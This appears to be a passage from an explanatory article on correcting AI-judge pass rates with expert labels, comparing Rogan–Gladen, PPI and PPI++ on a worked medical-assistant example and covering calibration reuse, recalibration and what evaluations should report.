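Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator is Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. For this judge, *J* is 0.50, and the corrected rate is

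*θ* = (0.600 + 0.588 − 1) / 0.497 = 0.38

So only about 38% of the new answers are acceptable. As a check, about 379 of every 1,000 answers would be acceptable, and the judge would pass 344 of them. It would also pass 256 of the 621 unacceptable answers, for a total of 600 passes.

The formula can give impossible results. This judge would be expected to pass 41% of answers even if all were unacceptable, so a raw pass rate of 35% would produce a negative estimate. Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero, but that can be badly wrong. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged no defects in a batch of an AI agent's work, although human reviewers confirmed 23. The corrected defect rate was zero or less, because the formula can't recover defects when the judge flags nothing.

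### The margin of error

The estimate of 38% is very uncertain because the specificity comes from only 17 answers and the sensitivity from 33. The delta method estimates how much the uncertainty in each input affects the result. Writing *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity, the variance is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / *J*²

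where *n* is the number of new answers, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of unacceptable and acceptable answers in the annotation set.

| Source of uncertainty | Term in the brackets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, from 1,000 new answers | 0.00024 | 4% |
| Specificity, from 17 unacceptable answers | 0.00550 | 90% |
| Sensitivity, from 33 acceptable answers | 0.00036 | 6% |

The terms add up to 0.0061, and dividing by *J*² gives a variance of 0.025. The standard error is therefore 0.16 and the 95% margin is about 31 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 69%, a range that includes the raw 60%.

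Grading a million new answers instead of 1,000 would reduce the margin only from 31 points to 30. An ordinary margin for the raw pass rate would be 3 points, because it doesn't account for the judge's errors. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, ordinary 95% intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the bias was small. Their corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

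The delta method is less reliable with so few labels. Lee and colleagues therefore add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to the counts for both sensitivity and specificity, and also adjust the centre of the interval. For the medical assistant, the resulting interval is 2% to 65%.

Simulation can also produce the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to count how often different reviewers of a paper made similar points. The researchers resampled the papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity and applying the correction formula. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval.

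### Choosing which answers to label

Since most of the uncertainty comes from the 17 unacceptable answers, the doctors should label more of those. Lee and colleagues derive this rule for dividing a fixed number of labels:

*m*₀ ≈ *m*₁ × (1/*p* − 1) × √((1 − *Sp*)/(1 − *Se*))

They suggest first labelling a small pilot set, such as ten answers of each kind, to estimate the error rates. For the medical judge, the rule gives about 1.4 unacceptable answers for each acceptable one. With 50 answers, that means 29 unacceptable and 21 acceptable, which would reduce the margin from 31 points to 25. The rule assumes that sensitivity and specificity are close to 1, which isn't true here. Minimising the variance directly gives 37 unacceptable and 13 acceptable answers, but that would only reduce the margin to 24 points.

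However, nobody knows which answers are unacceptable until the doctors have read them. If developers look for unacceptable answers only among those the judge failed, they will overestimate its specificity, because they will miss the ones it passed. They could instead use answers that users complained about, but these may have more obvious faults than other unacceptable answers.

The doctors' labels may also be more useful without the judge. If the 50 answers were a random sample of the answers the developers want to report on, the doctors' own pass rate of 66% would have a margin of error of only 13 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge does better than the human labels alone. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least about 85% on both, even with unlimited judged answers and a true pass rate of 50%, where the judge helps most. None of the seven judges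 they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity. It measures how far the judge's average is from the experts' on the annotated answers and subtracts the difference:

*θ* = *p* − (1/*m*) Σ(*ŷⱼ* − *yⱼ*)

where *m* is the number of annotated answers, and *ŷⱼ* and *yⱼ* are the judge's and the experts' verdicts on answer *j*, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The judge passed 37 of the 50 answers and the doctors passed 33, so the judge's rate was 8 points too high. The corrected rate for the new answers is therefore 60% − 8% = 52%.

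A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when it is less informative:

*θ* = *ȳ* + *λ*(*p* − *p*ₐ)

Here *ȳ* is the experts' pass rate on the annotated answers and *p*ₐ is the judge's pass rate on the same answers. Setting *λ* = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting *λ* = 0 leaves the judge out. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any fixed *λ* gives an unbiased estimate, even if the judge is biased. In this example, a *λ* of about 0.55 minimises the variance, so the estimate is 0.66 + 0.55 × (0.60 − 0.74) = 0.58.

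| Method | Acceptable answers | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 60% | ±3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 38% | ±31 points |
| PPI | 52% | ±13 points |
| PPI++ | 58% | ±11 points |
| Doctors' labels alone | 66% | ±13 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large random samples, PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on people's votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other chatbots, using 10% of the votes for calibration. The 90% intervals were 76–96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35–44 with PPI and 27–30 with PPI++. But the 41 to 49 calibration votes alone would have given an interval about 25 points wide, so these judges, whose *J* was only between 0.14 and 0.46, seem to have added nothing useful.

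A better judge reduces the number of human labels needed. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends using a judge if its squared correlation with the human scores is at least 0.4, the level at which each human label is worth about 1.5 labels without the judge. He considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The medical judge's squared correlation is 0.29, so with PPI++ the doctors' 50 labels are worth about 69. Arawjo's software, evalstats, does not apply the correction with fewer than 15 human labels.

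### What each method assumes

PPI assumes that the annotated answers are a random sample of the answers being reported on. Rogan–Gladen assumes only that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets, so the share of acceptable answers can differ between them.

In the medical example, the judge passed 74% of the annotated answers but only 60% of the new ones. If both sets came from the same source, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 5% of the time, so the new answers probably differ from the annotated ones. If they are worse but no harder to judge, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is unbiased, while PPI's 52% is about 14 points too high. If they are also harder to judge, both methods can be wrong. It is safest for the doctors to score a random sample of the new answers.

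An annotation set that includes deliberately chosen answers needs more care. For PPI, developers can weight each answer in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. They should also fix the selection rule in advance, because most of these methods assume they did, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). Rogan–Gladen still works if the set has extra unacceptable answers, but not if it is full of answers near the judge's pass mark, where the judge makes more mistakes than usual.

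### Reusing one calibration for two models

Labels are expensive, so a developer may want to measure the judge's error rates on one assistant's answers and reuse them for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this reuse on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. A judge read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. Fiedler knew from the benchmark's answer key which model was more accurate.

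On biology questions, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%. But the judge, Mistral Large, was much better at assessing Qwen, with a *J* of 0.38 compared with 0.09 for Gemma. Most of the gap came from sensitivity. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's.

Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration. The shared correction used only Qwen's labels, as if Qwen were an existing model and Gemma a new one with no labels. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

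| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

The shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind in biology, with an interval nowhere near zero, although Gemma was really ahead. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, led to the same mistake. When two models share the same error rates, the specificity terms cancel and the corrected difference is

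*θ*_A − *θ*_B = (*p*_A − *p*_B) / *J*

The raw difference of −12.7 points was already in the wrong direction, and dividing it by 0.38 made it nearly three times as large. Dividing by any positive *J* would have kept the wrong sign. PPI++ has the same problem when models share a calibration set, because it then reduces to the Rogan–Gladen formula, as Fiedler shows.

PPI++ with separate labels identified the right winner using the same total number of labels as the shared correction. However, it overestimated Gemma's lead, and its interval just missed the true value. The error may be partly due to chance, since the study used only one random division of the questions.

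In mathematics, the judge's *J* was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The shared correction still made one model look clearly better, though the two were almost equally accurate. A non-significant difference in *J* is therefore not enough to justify sharing the labels.

### Consequences for leaderboards

Correcting every model on a leaderboard with the same error rates doesn't change the ranking. It only widens the gaps between models, which could make a wrong ranking look more convincing. To change the ranking, developers need expert labels for each model.

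Even when a judge agrees closely with experts, comparing systems on its uncorrected scores can be misleading. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was highest when quadratic weighted kappa was roughly between 0.80 and 0.90, and it returned to normal only above 0.99. This is probably because a very consistent judge can repeat a small bias so regularly that it looks like a real difference between systems.

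Correcting each system separately may leave no clear winner. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), separate correction reduced the difference between two experimental conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. The paper concludes that such a result can't support a headline claim. Leaderboard maintainers could give models with overlapping results the same rank, or collect more expert labels for the closest ones.

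### Recalibrating after a change

Updating an assistant can cause the same problem as switching to a different one. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared 20 pairs of older and newer coding agents on 250 software problems, with automated tests to check whether each solution worked. Across three judges, the raw verdicts misstated the difference between versions by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the newer version's results with the judges' error rates on the older version increased the average error to 19.5 points.

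On the same problems, the judges accepted failed solutions from the stronger half of the agents 21–26 percentage points more often than failed solutions from the weaker half. A better medical assistant might likewise make mistakes that sound more plausible, so the judge's specificity could fall as the assistant improves.

Different changes require different amounts of new expert work:

| What changes | What the experts do | What the developers do |
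|---|---|---|
| The judge or its prompt | Nothing new, unless the old labels helped tune the new judge | Rerun the judge on the labelled answers |
| The assistant | Score a sample of its new answers | Recalculate the error rates from those answers |
| The users' questions | Score a random sample of recent answers | Compare the judge's errors with the earlier ones |
| The rubric | Rescore every answer the change could affect | Rerun the judge with the new rubric |

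As Li points out, regrading old answers can't reveal mistakes that the judge makes only on a new assistant's answers.

A small sample can't prove that the old error rates still apply, either. With 50 labels for each version of the medical assistant, a difference in the judge's *J* would have to be about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so a gap of 0.29, the size found in Fiedler's biology test, would fall short.

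When developers compare two versions, the doctors should score both versions' answers to the same questions, because some questions are harder for both. Developers can then apply PPI++ to the difference between the two answers' scores. However, the judge may not save much work. In Li's tests with 80 labelled problems, using the judge's verdicts narrowed the confidence interval by only 5%.

### Several dimensions and graded scales

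Developers can apply these corrections to each pass-or-fail dimension separately, but the corrected rate may be too imprecise to use on dimensions where the judge is inaccurate. In the earlier held-out example, the judge's *J* was 0.79 for both factual accuracy and clarity, but only 0.20 for safety. The Rogan–Gladen correction would turn a 3-point error in the raw pass rate into an error of about 4 points for factual accuracy and 15 for safety.

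If an answer must pass every dimension, such as accuracy and safety, developers should correct the final verdict directly. They can't combine the corrected rates for each dimension into an overall rate, because those rates don't show how many answers fail more than one.

Rogan–Gladen also extends to graded scores, but needs many more labels. Developers have to estimate how often the judge gives each score to items with a given expert score, rather than just sensitivity and specificity. On a five-point scale, that means 20 rates. Lee and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 papers on a six-point scale and 200 expert labels. The judge gave 312 papers a "weak accept", although only 250 deserved it, and the correction brought the estimate down to 265. But the standard error rose from about 2 papers to 12. The researchers suggest merging categories if some scores are rare.

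PPI is simpler for an average score. If the judge's scores average 3.8 on new answers, and averaged 0.4 points higher than the doctors' scores on the annotated answers, the corrected average is 3.4. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* tested this kind of correction on workers' ratings of AI responses. The bias was at most 0.013, and the intervals contained the true value 92–98% of the time. To report the share of answers below a pass mark, developers should first convert both sets of scores to pass or fail.

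One correction won't fit every dimension. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared a cheap judge's scores with a stronger judge's. Subtracting a constant removed most of the cheap judge's error, and its helpfulness scores were then a good substitute for the stronger judge's. But its verbosity scores contained almost no information about which answers the stronger judge would consider too long. *Quantiles, Not Points* describes fitting a single correction across rubrics as still an open problem, so each dimension needs its own labels.

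### What to report

Few developers report enough to let readers judge their results. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% included any statistics at all. Based largely on Fiedler's checklist, a report should state:

- the raw result, the corrected result and the method of correction
- how many answers the experts labelled, how the developers chose them and which system wrote them
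- the judge's sensitivity, specificity and *J*, with intervals
- a confidence interval for the corrected result, and which sources of uncertainty it covers
- for comparisons, whether the systems shared a calibration set and how much *J* differed between them

It should also identify the versions of the judge, prompt and rubric.

For the medical assistant, the main result could read: "The judge passed 600 of 1,000 answers. After a Rogan–Gladen correction based on 50 doctor-labelled answers, we estimate that 38% were acceptable (95% interval: 7% to 69%)." This interval is too wide to decide whether to release the assistant, so the doctors would need to label more answers first. As with the pass marks, the developers should choose the correction method in advance, and not switch to PPI++ afterwards because its estimate of 58% looks better. If *J* is low, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim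 instead of looking for a more favourable estimate.
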